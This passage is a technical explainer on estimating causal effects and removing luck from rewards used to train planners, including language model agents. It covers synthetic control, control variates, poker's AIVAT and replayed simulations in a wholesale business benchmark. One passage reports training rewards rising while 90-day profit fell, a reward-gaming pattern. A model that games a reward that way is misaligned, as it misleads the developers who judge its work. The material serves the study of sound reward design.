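The region weights w make the comparison regions follow the same path as the treated one, up to a constant gap. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) explains that the time weights λ give more weight to the earlier periods that best predict how the comparison regions did afterwards. A penalty makes the method less likely to put nearly all the weight on a few regions. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) shows how the older methods fit the formula. Setting every w to 1/J and giving each earlier period the same λ produces ordinary difference-in-differences. Synthetic control keeps the fitted w but sets every λ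 to zero, so it compares levels rather than changes.

For the grocer, the combined method puts all the time weight on the second week, because the regions' changes from that week to the launch (8, 11 and 1) are more alike than their changes from the first week (10, 17 and 1). With a very light penalty, the region weights are about 0.29 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.14 for C, and the estimated effect is 3.29. A heavier penalty moves the weights towards one third each and the estimate towards 5.33. The analyst still has to decide how far to trust region C, but can adjust that trust gradually by changing the penalty.

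### Forecasting from the region's own history

A chain may have only one or two regions left on the old plan, or none. The fallback is to forecast the region's profit from its own past. Analysts often use a structural time series, a model that splits an outcome into a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern, each of which can drift:

Yₜ = μₜ + sₜ + εₜ, with μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δₜ + ηₜ

Here μ is the level, δ is the slope, s is the seasonal pattern, and ε and η are random noise. CausalImpact, a software package from Google, fits this kind of model to the period before a launch, forecasts the period after it, and takes the difference between the actual and forecast outcomes as the effect. It also gives a range for the forecast. The analyst can add comparison series as predictors.

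Two weeks are far too few to fit such a model, but a straight line through them illustrates the problem. Profit rose from 96 to 100, so the line predicts 104 for the next week, and the estimated effect is 8. This estimate excludes the growth that was already under way but still includes the gain from cheaper fuel, because fuel became cheaper after those two weeks and a region's own past can't reveal a new shock. The forecast also gets less accurate the further ahead it goes. If the level takes an independent random step each week with a standard deviation of $2,000, the forecast error after twelve weeks has a standard deviation of about $6,900, even if the model is correct.

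This fallback therefore works best for short plans in businesses with long, regular histories and few outside shocks. For the grocery region, four baselines that look defensible give estimates of 12, 8, 5.33 and 2.5 for the plan's contribution, and we can't tell from the twelve profit figures alone which is right.

### Why a good match to the past can mislead

Analysts usually judge a synthetic control by how closely it follows the treated unit before the treatment. Ferguson and Ross (2021), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, show why this is risky. They used data from a study of California's 1989 tobacco program to build synthetic versions of Virginia and Delaware, which had no such program. Both synthetic versions followed actual cigarette sales closely before 1989 but predicted sales in 2000 poorly. For Virginia, different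 weights would have predicted 2000 sales exactly while matching the earlier years only slightly worse, so the fit before 1989 gave little basis for choosing between the two sets of weights.

Ferman and Pinto explain why a longer history may not help. They assume that the outcome of unit j without the treatment is

Yⱼₜ(0) = cⱼ + δₜ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

In their notation, c is a permanent difference, δ is a shock that affects every unit equally, λ is a hidden factor such as tourism, μ is the unit's exposure to that factor, and ε is private luck. (These λ and μ are unrelated to the time weights and levels in the earlier formulas.) A good synthetic unit should have the same exposure as the treated one. But as the history grows, the method settles on the weights that minimize

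(c₁ − Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ)² + Ω(μ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ)² + σ²(1 + Σⱼ wⱼ²)

where Ω is the variance of the hidden factor and σ² is the variance of private luck. The first two terms are small when the weights match the treated unit's level and exposure. The last term is small when the weights are spread over many units, so that their private luck averages out. The method compromises between the two aims, and the compromise does not disappear with more data.

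Suppose a coastal region gets the new plan, and the chain has two other regions, one coastal with the same exposure to tourism and one inland with none. The right baseline is the other coastal region alone. If tourism and private luck have equal variances, however, the fitted weights approach ⅔ for the coastal region and ⅓ for the inland one, even as the analyst collects more weeks of history. If head office then launches new plans in weeks when tourism adds $12,000 to profit on the coast, the baseline includes only $8,000 of that, and the other $4,000 is wrongly credited to the plan. This is residual confounding, and it would inflate the reward of every plan launched in the tourist season. If tourism had four times the variance of private luck, the error would fall to $2,000.

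This problem can remain even when the match is exact. Ferman and Pinto note that the bias remains when the history is so short that the weights match it by overfitting, which may well happen in the grocery example.

Ferman and Pinto also compare synthetic control with difference-in-differences. When treatment is unrelated to the hidden factors and conditions are stable, synthetic control that allows a permanent gap has errors at least as small on average as difference-in-differences. When treatment is related to the factors, both methods are generally biased. They expect synthetic control to be less biased in most cases because its weights are chosen to approximate the treated unit's exposure. In the coastal example, the equal weights used in difference-in-differences would leave $6,000 of tourism in the estimate instead of $4,000. But they also construct an example where synthetic control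 is more biased. They suggest treating a large difference between the two estimates as a warning that both are biased.

### Judging uncertainty when only one region has the plan

Standard error formulas fail when only one unit is treated, because they estimate the noise in the treated group from the differences among its members. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports a simulation with one treated unit, 100 comparison units and no true effect. A test meant to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so 84 percent of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15 percent. The paper also surveys several alternatives that estimate the noise from other units or other periods.

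In a placebo test, the analyst pretends that each comparison region in turn got the plan, estimates its "effect" in the same way, and checks whether the real estimate is unusually large by comparison. In the grocery data, comparing each of the three regions with the other two gives placebo effects of 2 for A, 6.5 for B and −8.5 for C. Two of these are further from zero than the real estimate of 5.33, so a difference-in-differences estimate of that size is not unusual for these regions, even without a plan.

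With so few regions, the test could not have produced strong evidence anyway. If there are N comparison units, the treated unit's estimate will be the most extreme by chance about once in N + 1 times, so three comparison regions cannot give a p-value below 0.25. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that a test at the 5 percent level needs at least 20 comparison units. The test also assumes that the treated unit's errors resemble the comparison units' errors. Averages are usually noisier for small units, so the test produces too many false alarms when the treated unit is small. Analysts can correct for size only if they have many comparison units.

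Conformal inference instead compares the week after the launch with other weeks. The analyst assumes that the plan had no effect, fits the baseline to all the weeks, including the week after the launch, and records how far the baseline misses in each. The p-value is the share of weeks in which the miss is at least as large as in the week after the launch. The analyst then repeats the test for other assumed effects, and those it does not reject form an interval for the plan's effect.

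Including the launch week in the fit is important. In the grocery example, the weights were chosen to match the first two weeks but not the third, the launch week. The misses of 0 in the first two weeks therefore don't show how large ordinary errors are, and they make the launch week's miss of 2.5 look extraordinary. The method also needs a long history, because with T weeks in all, the p-value cannot fall below 1/T. It suits a grocer with years of weekly records and only a few regions, but it works badly if the launch falls in an unusual period such as the week before Christmas.

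Prediction intervals allow for an effect that itself varies, for example with the weather. The version developed by Cattaneo and colleagues combines uncertainty about the weights with uncertainty about the shocks that arrive after the treatment. The interval is designed to contain the effect that occurred on this occasion, which is what a developer needs to reward a particular plan.

All of these methods can fail when the synthetic unit drifts away from the real one. Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, addresses this by splitting the periods before the treatment in two. The analyst fits the weights on the earlier block, then measures the gap between the real and synthetic units in the later block. Since the later block played no part in the fit, its gaps are genuine prediction errors. The analyst extends their trend past the treatment date and subtracts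 it. The interval around the result has a half-width of

B + t × s

where s is the standard error estimated from the later block, t is the usual critical value from Student's distribution, and B is the largest bias possible under a limit that the analyst states in advance. The limit might be that the gap continues in a straight line, or that its slope changes by no more than a certain amount each year. If the limit holds and the noise is bell-shaped and independent over time, a 95 percent interval contains the true effect at least 95 percent of the time, even in a short history.

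Spruk compared the methods in simulations with 14 comparison units, 11 periods before the treatment and 10 after it. The treated unit always started below every comparison unit, so an exact match in levels was impossible. Each method's intervals were meant to contain the true effect 95 percent of the time, and the table shows how often they did.

| Method | Grows like the comparison units | Grows more slowly than all of them | Noise persists over time | Shock to the treated unit before treatment |
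|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and noise from the same periods | 82% | 99% | 61% | 9% |
| Placebo | 93% | 31% | 65% | 39% |
| Conformal | 94% | 41% | 97% | 96% |
| Prediction interval | 99% | 100% | 85% | 40% |
| Split history, trend extended | 95% | 95% | 77% | 99% |

The method in the first row had an advantage because it received the true limit on the drift. The conformal intervals were about 0.9 wide for a true effect of 0.3, too wide to be much use. Prediction intervals were slightly narrower than the split-history ones (0.24 against 0.27) when the treated unit grew like the others, but nearly twice as wide when it grew more slowly. The split-history method failed when noise persisted. Its coverage also fell to 77 percent when the gap curved, and to 23 percent if the treated unit's path bent more than any comparison unit's. Allowing for the right amount of curvature restored coverage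 to 97 percent, but this requires knowing that amount.

Spruk also reanalyzed three classic studies. In the one on West Germany, the estimated effect of reunification can change sign depending on how drift is treated. With one set of weights, subtracting the average gap over the later years before reunification gives a gain of $629 in annual output per person, while extending the trend in that gap gives a loss of $2,112. The loss remains statistically significant even if the gap's trend bends more than it does for any of the 16 comparison countries, but this no longer holds if the analysis leaves out 1990, when a monetary union preceded reunification. In the California study, the estimated fall in cigarette sales stops being significant if the trend bends even very slightly, by less than it did in 34 of the 38 comparison states.

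For rewards, the width of these intervals matters more than whether they exclude zero, because training draws on many plans and no single estimate has to be significant. Discarding the insignificant estimates would be a mistake, because the remaining plans would disproportionately be lucky ones. The drift in Spruk's examples is more worrying, because it can become residual confounding.

### Testing a comparison group on new data

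The best evidence that a comparison group works is that it predicts outcomes in periods that weren't used to choose it. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set*, ran this test for the peer groups that boards use in executive pay. For each firm, their algorithm searched for the peers whose average stock return had most closely followed the firm's own over the past 36 months. It could choose only firms in the same broad industry that were no more than eight times larger or smaller. The researchers then measured how closely the group followed the firm over the next 36 months.

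On average, the chosen peers explained 63.3 percent of the variance in a firm's returns during the months used to select them, but only 39.5 percent afterwards. If the same percentages applied to the grocer's $15,000 of outside variation, a developer who relied on the fit to past data would expect the adjusted outcome to have a standard deviation of about $9,100, when it would actually be about $11,700. The developer would greatly overestimate how much noise the adjustment removes.

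Bloomfield and colleagues also compared the algorithm with real boards. Among firms that chose their own peers, the board's group explained 54.1 percent of the variance in later returns, the algorithm's group 50.0 percent and a random group from the same industry 28 percent. The boards and the algorithm both did much better than random choice, though the algorithm did not beat the boards, which could also use information about the future of each business. When the algorithm could choose any firm of any size, its fit to past returns rose to 96.3 percent but its fit to later returns fell. Limits based on knowledge of the business, such as comparing only stores that sell similar goods to similar customers, protect against this overfitting.

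A grocer can run the same test before launching a plan. The analyst sets aside the most recent ten weeks, chooses regions and weights using only the earlier weeks, and checks how well the baseline predicts the ten weeks set aside. The baselines tested should include the simple average of all regions, which needs no fitting and may well predict best if the history is short. The analyst must also choose regions that the plan will not affect, for example by drawing away their shoppers.

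The analyst should choose the comparison group before seeing the plan's results. Bloomfield and colleagues found that when firms' peer groups filtered out less risk than they could have, the firms tended to choose peers that were easier to beat, especially where governance was weak. In the grocery data, with equal weights, dropping region C gives an effect of 2.5, dropping A gives 6 and dropping B gives 7.5. A team that picked its comparison regions after the launch could therefore triple the planner's reward without changing any profit figures.

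## How can chance be subtracted using what the plan could not affect?

Comparison regions let an analyst see a shock only through its effect on their profits, but the analyst can often measure the shock directly, because fuel prices and weather data are public. Statisticians call a quantity a control variate if it moves with the outcome but the plan cannot affect it. Subtracting the right amount of it removes luck even if no region stayed on the old plan.

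### How much to subtract

Let X be the control variate, such as the price of fuel, and E[X] its long-run average. The adjusted outcome is

Y_adj = Y − c(X − E[X])

where c is the change in profit that goes with one unit of X. Since X − E[X] averages zero, the adjustment leaves the average outcome unchanged whatever c is. The variance does depend on c:

Var(Y_adj) = Var(Y) + c²Var(X) − 2c Cov(Y, X)

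This is lowest at c* = Cov(Y, X)/Var(X), which leaves

Var(Y_adj) = Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. With several predictors, the analyst combines them into one prediction of the outcome, and ρ² is the share of the variance that this prediction explains.

Suppose fuel prices, weather, holidays and similar predictors explain 84 percent of the outside variation in the grocery region's weekly profit. The remaining 16 percent of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of $15,000 × √0.16 = $6,000. The table shows how the remaining variation depends on the correlation. Its last column uses the earlier example of training on two plans that differ by $2,000 a week, which took 225 outcomes without adjustment.

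| Correlation with profit | Variance explained | Standard deviation left | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $15,000 | 225 |
| 0.50 | 25% | $13,000 | 169 |
| 0.80 | 64% | $9,000 | 81 |
| 0.92 | 84% | $6,000 | 36 |
| 0.98 | 96% | $3,000 | 9 |

Weak predictors barely help, and even with good ones, a single result is hard to interpret. With a standard deviation of $6,000, the better of the two plans has the higher adjusted profit about 59 times in 100, up from 54.

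Using a coefficient other than c* adds (c − c*)²Var(X) to the variance, so a coefficient more than twice the best one is worse than no adjustment. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) shows more generally that the extra variance depends on the gap between the predictor used and the best possible one. Subtracting the average profit of other regions fixes c at 1. When all luck was regional, that subtraction raised the standard deviation from $15,000 to about $15,800. A coefficient estimated from enough data would have been close to zero and done almost no harm.

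### Online experiments

Technology companies routinely use control variates in online experiments. A company shows a new version of its product to a random group of users and compares them with users who still see the old one. Some people use the product far more than others, which makes the group averages noisy. CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data) uses each user's behavior before the experiment as X.

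Suppose users who get a new search page made 10.4 searches a week before the experiment and make 11.0 during it, while the other group made 10.0 before and makes 10.2 during. The raw difference during the experiment is 0.8. If each extra search before the experiment predicts half an extra search during it, the earlier gap accounts for 0.2 and the estimated effect is 0.6. Difference-in-differences would subtract the whole earlier gap and give 0.4. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reported that CUPED, the method that gives 0.6 here, cut variance by about 50 percent on Microsoft's Bing, so an experiment needed only half as many users or half as much time.

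The method can add noise if the coefficient is wrong. Some companies estimate one coefficient from all users together, but it may suit neither group if the new version changes how past behavior predicts present behavior. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1 percent of experiments at ByteDance, and recommends estimating a separate coefficient for each group.

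In *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced the single past measurement with a machine-learned prediction based on many. They tested it on 48 metrics at Facebook, with about 400,000 users for each and no real difference between the groups. Variance fell by 72 to 74 percent on average compared with no adjustment, and by 19 percent compared with adjusting only for the past value of the same metric.

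The method puts the prediction into a regression instead of subtracting it outright, so a useless prediction gets a coefficient near zero. In large samples, the adjusted result is then never noisier than the unadjusted one. The method also predicts each user's outcome with a model trained only on other users, because a flexible model trained on the same users could nearly reproduce their outcomes, including the effect of the new version. The adjustment would then remove much of that effect.

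The grocer should not expect reductions this large from past data alone. In an online experiment, both groups experience the same news and weather, so shocks after the launch largely cancel when the groups are compared, and past data remove lasting differences between users. A single region has no randomly chosen comparison group to cancel those shocks, so the grocer needs predictors measured while the plan is running. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that even in online experiments, past data are often missing or unrelated to the metric.

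The lack of a control group also makes prediction errors more harmful. *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (2026) explains that a randomized comparison can use a biased prediction model, because the same bias appears in both groups and cancels. If the grocer's model is always $3,000 too low, every plan gains $3,000 and the ranking doesn't change. But if it is too low only in booms, it favors plans that run in booms.

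The grocer also has little data for estimating the coefficients. Suppose ten predictors would explain 84 percent of the variation if their coefficients were known exactly. With coefficients estimated from 30 independent weeks, the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in new weeks would be about $7,600 instead of $6,000, assuming bell-shaped data. With 104 weeks it would be about $6,300. The estimates should use weeks under the old plan, so that the coefficients don't include effects of the new one.

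### Correcting each chance event in poker

In poker, chance enters one deal at a time, and researchers know the probability of every card. This allows a sequential version of the control variate. After each deal, the analyst adds a correction to the player's result:

correction = Σₐ p(a)u(a) − u(o)

Here o is the card that came, a runs over all the cards that could have come, p(a) is the probability of each, and u is an estimate of the value of the player's position after that card. Suppose a helpful card comes one time in five and makes the position worth 40 chips, while any other card makes it worth 5. The expected value is 12 chips, so the correction is −28 after a helpful card and +7 after any other. The average correction is 0.2 × (−28) + 0.8 × 7 = 0.

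The average is zero for any estimate u:

Σₒ p(o)[Σₐ p(a)u(a) − u(o)] = Σₐ p(a)u(a) − Σₒ p(o)u(o) = 0

The corrected result is therefore unbiased even if u is a poor guide to the game. A better u only removes more noise.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) extends this method in two ways. When the evaluators know a player's strategy, they also correct for the player's own random choices, since good poker players randomize between actions such as betting and folding. They then average over all the hidden cards the player could have held. The opponent can't see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the player held, so one game provides information about many. The paper tested the methods on a million games of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself.

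| What the method adjusts for | Standard deviation (chips) | Games needed, compared with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.96 | 100% |
| Chance events | 21.29 | 67% |
| Chance events and hidden cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| Chance events, hidden cards and the player's own choices (AIVAT) | 8.10 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so researchers need about a tenth as many games for the same precision. It also worked in games against people. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes 44,852 games between the program DeepStack and 33 professional players. DeepStack's winnings per game were 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) in the raw results and 486 ± 40 with AIVAT.

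Much of this gain is unavailable when training a planner. AIVAT estimates how good a player is on average, so it treats the player's choice of action as noise. In training, the reward has to measure the differences between the planner's possible plans, but a perfect correction for the planner's choices would give every plan in the same situation the same score. The correction for chance events is still usable, but in this test it cut the standard deviation by only 18 percent.

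The same correction fixes the problem in the grocer's heatwave example, where a planner that always ordered extra salads looked good in a hot week. It gives the planner credit for using the forecast but not for luck. Extra salads earn $3,000 in a hot week and lose $1,000 in any other, so an order based on a 70 percent chance of heat gains $1,800 on average. The correction is −$1,200 if the week turns out hot and +$2,800 if it doesn't, so the order scores $1,800 either way. The same order made without a forecast scores −$200 in any weather.

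### When the value estimates are poor

The proof requires the analyst to fix u before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead chose u to minimize the variance on the same hands they were evaluating, 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus against human experts. Every player then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By choosing u to favor a particular conclusion, they could also make any given player appear either to have won or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance in both cases.

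A value function fixed in advance can still add noise if it is inaccurate. Kim and Sandholm trained one on only 1,000 hands at a time and tested it on other hands. Adjusting with it raised the standard error of Pluribus's win rate from 88 for the raw results to 99. They then gave less weight to hands where the value function was less certain, which lowered the standard error to 75. The weighted version would need 43 percent fewer hands than the unweighted version for the same precision, but only about 27 percent fewer than the raw results.

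The weighting can introduce bias if the weights are related to the results. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at only 3 in their data. It could be larger for a planner, because a value function trained on ordinary plans will give its least certain estimates for unusual ones. If the unusual plans are the best, the weighting will understate how well the planner is doing.

### Skill and luck in a sequence of decisions

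Pan and Schölkopf apply the same idea to any sequence of decisions. Let V(s) be the return the current planner can expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) the return it can expect if it takes action a there. Two differences then separate skill from luck:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

A is the action's advantage, and B is how much better the next situation s′ turned out than expected after that action. Leaving out discounting of later rewards, the total return G is

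G = V(s₀) + Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Suppose the region's expected weekly profit is $100,000 before the planner acts, and the new plan raises it to $102,000. Fuel then becomes cheaper, which raises the expected profit to $109,000. The planner responds by ordering more stock, which raises it to $110,000, and the region actually earns $112,000. Skill accounts for 2,000 + 1,000 = $3,000 of the gain and luck for 7,000 + 2,000 = $9,000. If the poker analyst uses V as the value estimate u, the correction for a chance event is −B.

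In Pan and Schölkopf's video games with random events, their method learned better policies when it estimated luck than when it did not. In games without random events, estimating luck made little difference, as expected.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) object in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that the advantage averages over possible futures and does not describe what the action contributed in a particular case. In their example, the first action leads either to a situation where the final action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. If the agent still acts at random, both paths have an expected reward of one half, so the advantage gives the first action no credit on either. Similarly, a grocery plan that makes later deliveries more flexible may earn no credit until the planner learns to use that flexibility.

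### Subtracting what the plan changed

The most serious mistake is to adjust for something the plan affected. For example, a price cut attracts shoppers, so adjusting for footfall, the number of shoppers who visit, removes part of the price cut's effect on profit. This mistake is easy to make because footfall predicts profit well.

Suppose past data show that each extra shopper adds $3 to weekly profit. The table compares a price cut that attracts 2,000 shoppers with a price rise that drives away the same number.

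| | Price cut | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from shoppers gained or lost | +$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Change in profit from higher or lower prices | −$4,000 | +$4,000 |
| True plan effect | +$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Estimate after adjusting for footfall | −$4,000 | +$4,000 |

The adjustment reverses the ranking, so training would teach the planner to raise prices and drive shoppers away. In general, if the plan changes X by δ, the adjustment shifts the estimated effect by −cδ. More data will not remove this error. Nor does a better fit show that the adjustment is safe, since adjusting for footfall might raise the share of variance explained from 84 to 95 percent because so much of any plan's effect passes through it.

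Guo and colleagues treat any variable recorded before the experiment starts as safe to adjust for. The grocer also needs later information, such as fuel prices during the plan. The analyst can't use actual footfall, but can use the footfall that fuel prices and the weather would have produced under the old plan.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) apply a similar rule to reinforcement learning in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They let a baseline use later events, but constrain the information it extracts to contain nothing about the agent's actions. A grocer that assigns plans to regions at random can similarly test whether an adjustment variable helps predict which plan a region received. If it does, the plan probably changed the variable. With only a few launches, the test will miss small effects. Without random assignment, it can raise false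 alarms, because a boom may predict bold plans without being caused by them.

### Forecasts in place of card probabilities

A business can estimate the probabilities of outside events from weather forecasts, futures prices for fuel and records of how often suppliers have missed deliveries. It can estimate what each event is worth from past profits. The poker proof holds even if those values are wrong, but it requires correct probabilities, which are known for a deck of cards and can only be estimated for a business.

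In the heatwave example, suppose the analyst thinks extra salads earn $2,000 in a hot week, when they actually earn $3,000. The corrected score then varies with the weather, but it still averages the correct $1,800. Now suppose the values are right, but the analyst sets the chance of heat at 50 percent instead of the true 70 percent. The score becomes 0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $1,000 in every week, which looks precise but is $800 too low. This error affects only plans with extra salads, so it is a form of residual confounding.

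Pan and Schölkopf face the same difficulty in video games whose probabilities are unknown. They train a separate model of the games' random events, so their luck terms average only approximately zero. They trained each agent on 10 million frames of play, but a grocer with ten years of records has about 520 weeks of data.

Wrong probabilities do less damage if every plan receives the same correction. If the analyst corrects for what the heatwave would have added under the old plan, a wrong probability shifts all the scores for that week equally. However, luck from the new plan's extra exposure to the heat stays in the reward. Correcting for each plan's own exposure is therefore best kept for events with a long forecasting record, where the analyst can check that about 70 percent of the weeks given a 70 percent chance of heat were hot. The analyst can't check forecasts this way for a port strike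 that happens once a decade, so the correction based on the old plan is safer.

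## What does replaying the same shocks with a different plan add?

If a grocery chain could run the same week twice, once under each of two plans, both plans would face the same shocks and the difference in profit would come from the plans. The chain would not need to estimate how fuel prices or the weather affected profit. No company can rerun a week, but a simulator can test both plans against the same shocks. Researchers who simulate factories and warehouses call this common random numbers, because the program gives both plans the same random draws.

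### How shared shocks cancel

For two plans with profits Y_A and Y_B,

Var(Y_A − Y_B) = Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) − 2 Cov(Y_A, Y_B)

In separate runs, the covariance is zero. With the grocery region's outside variation of $15,000, the difference in profit has a standard deviation of about $21,200, so a plan that is better by $2,000 comes out ahead only 54 times in 100. If both plans face the same shocks and their profits have a correlation of 0.98, the variance of the difference falls from 450 to 450 − 441 = 9, with profits measured in thousands of dollars. The standard deviation falls to $3,000, so the better plan comes out ahead 75 times in 100.

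A shock cancels completely only if it affects both plans equally. In the heatwave example, $4,000 of the hot weather's effect cancels, and the new plan's extra $3,000 stays in the difference between the plans.

*Deep Controlled Learning for Inventory Control* (2020) compares order sizes using the same random draws for each, a technique called common random numbers. Simulated costs vary so much that telling two similar orders apart could take too many separate runs. Using the same draws can also make a comparison less precise. If one plan does well in hot weeks and the other in cold ones, their profits may have a correlation of −0.2, and simulating both under the same weather raises the standard deviation of the difference from $21,200 with separate runs to $23,200. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examined this in a simulated economy, using the same seed (the number that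 determines a simulator's random draws) for each alternative. Outcomes were often positively correlated, which made comparisons more precise without requiring more runs. With no correlation, pairing does no better than separate runs.

Reusing the random seed may not give two plans the same shocks. If a program takes its random numbers in sequence from one list, a plan that places one extra order can use up one extra number, which changes every later shock. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes a pairing scheme that avoids this by giving each event its own label and random draw. If a supplier's truck is late on day 12 in one run, it is then late in every run, though the delay will do less harm under a plan with more stock.

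### Why answers to one prompt don't share later shocks

Replaying the same shocks is different from comparing several answers to the same prompt, which is what group methods such as GRPO do. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Back* that a shared prompt or starting situation does not make later random events the same. Four simulated runs of the grocery region can start with the same stock, prices and forecast, then each have different weather and deliveries.

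If the four runs have independent shocks, subtracting the average of the other three adds their luck to the result, as it does with comparison regions, and raises the standard deviation from $15,000 to about $17,300. If the developer uses the same draws in all four runs, the subtraction removes the part of the luck that affects them all equally.

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a model to advise an agent partway through a task. They stopped the agent at some step, generated 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent finish the task after each one. The runs were identical up to the advice, after which chance affected each one independently. The usual setup had only one run per piece of advice, so poor advice could earn a high reward if the agent happened to succeed anyway.

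### Replaying a wholesaler's quarter

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) used fixed draws to train a model to run a business. Their simulator, SMB Bench, has a language model buy produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurant and catering customers. Each morning the model looks up records and suppliers' quotes, places orders, and decides which customers to protect from shortages. When stock runs short, the wholesaler fills a protected customer's order by buying locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. Every morning is a new conversation, so the model's only information about earlier days comes from the records and its own notes.

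Many of a plan's consequences appear late. Each of six simulated businesses has a normal version and a version in which customers who receive short deliveries order less in later weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that fall 10 percent short reduce these customers' orders by two-thirds. In a third version, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. Bansal and colleagues fitted walk-in demand to a public dataset of fresh-food sales and based prices on US government reports.

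Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a program that follows experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795.

The simulator can return to any morning and continue with a different decision. Bansal and colleagues first used this to measure the cost of missed decisions. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a note to order more stock after a product sold out, but the model raised the order in only eight. Replaying these episodes with the orders described in the notes improved the quarter's result by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

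Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on replays. They took quarters that leading models had already played, picked a morning between day 60 and day 85, and replayed everything up to it. Qwen then played the rest of the quarter four times. The four continuations and the archived run had the same history and later shocks, so their final profits were directly comparable.

Every continuation ran to the end of the quarter because rewarding single restocking decisions had failed in an earlier experiment. The rewards rose while 90-day profit fell, because large orders for one product had used up cash and storage that other products needed.

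The reward was a single bit: 1 if the continuation finished without an error and beat the archived run's profit, and 0 otherwise. Each continuation's weight in the update was

A = (R − R̄)/R̄

where R is its reward and R̄ the average reward of the four. A single winner gets +3 and the three losers get −1 each. If all four win or all four lose, the model learns nothing from them. The table shows one group, which started on day 60 of a quarter with an unreliable supplier.

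| Produce ordered in the first three days | Profit compared with the archived run | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,364 kg | +$907 | 1 | +1 |
| 956 kg | +$748 | 1 | +1 |
| 667 kg | −$94 | 0 | −1 |
| 642 kg | −$105 | 0 | −1 |

The archived run lost $3,632, and all four continuations also lost money, so raw profit alone would make all five runs look bad. Comparing them under the same shocks shows that two of the continuations handled a difficult month better than the archived model did.

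Bansal and colleagues also tried rewards in dollars, scoring each continuation against the average of the other three. A continuation that ended in an error counted as a loss of $65,000. If the other three each finished about $45,000 above that, each earned a reward of about $15,000, even if it had done much worse than the archived run. On the same starting points, the share of continuations that finished without an error fell from 100 to 69 percent with dollar rewards, compared with 94 percent for the one-bit version. The two versions also turned rewards into weights differently, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Replaying the same shocks could not have prevented this problem, because it came from the size of the penalty, but a cap on losses might have.

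The one-bit reward doesn't reflect the size of gains and losses. Suppose one way of buying beats the archived run by $100 nine times in ten and falls $10,000 short the tenth time, for an average loss of $910. Another beats it by $2,000 eight times in ten and otherwise falls $500 short, for an average gain of $1,500. The first still gets the higher average one-bit reward, 0.9 compared with 0.8.

The training run was small, with 64 continuations in 16 groups. Only eight groups contained both winners and losers. In seven of the other eight, all four continuations lost to a strong archived run.

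Bansal and colleagues ran the final test on a business they had set aside. Given the same instructions, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 over 12 quarters and the untrained model lost $5,984. The gain was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, which gives a 95 percent interval from about −$700 to $3,700. Behavior changed more clearly. The trained model withdrew customers' protection 1.0 times a quarter instead of 5.8, and it had one quarter with a loss above $10,000, compared with three for the untrained model.

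Results from the validation business give little further support. The trained model led there by $1,203, but only because one of the untrained model's quarters ended in an error and was counted as −$25,000. Among completed quarters, the untrained model earned about $860 more.

The standard error of $1,133 is calculated as if the trained and untrained quarters were unrelated. Matching them by version and seed would reduce it if matched quarters tended to go well or badly together. In the published results they did not, and the matched standard error is about $1,290. A likely reason is that replay fixes the outside shocks but not the model's own random choices, which add up over 90 days. In the untrained model's worst quarter, it misread one ordinary onion order and withdrew protection 31 times in two days.

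### Editing what happened

A company has a record of last quarter but no simulator it can rerun with a different plan. Kim and colleagues propose learning a counterfactual world model instead. An ordinary world model predicts what will follow an action, so it has to generate the shocks itself. A counterfactual world model also receives the record of what happened after the action that was taken, and predicts how this would have differed under another action.

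Write the next situation as

x′ = f(x, a, u)

where x is the present situation, a the action and u the shock. The model works out which shocks could have produced the recorded x′, then applies f again with the same shock and a different action. In the simplest case, weekly profit in thousands of dollars is 100, plus 2 under the new plan, plus u. If the new plan earned 112, then u was 10, and the old plan would have earned 110. The model never had to predict that fuel would become cheaper.

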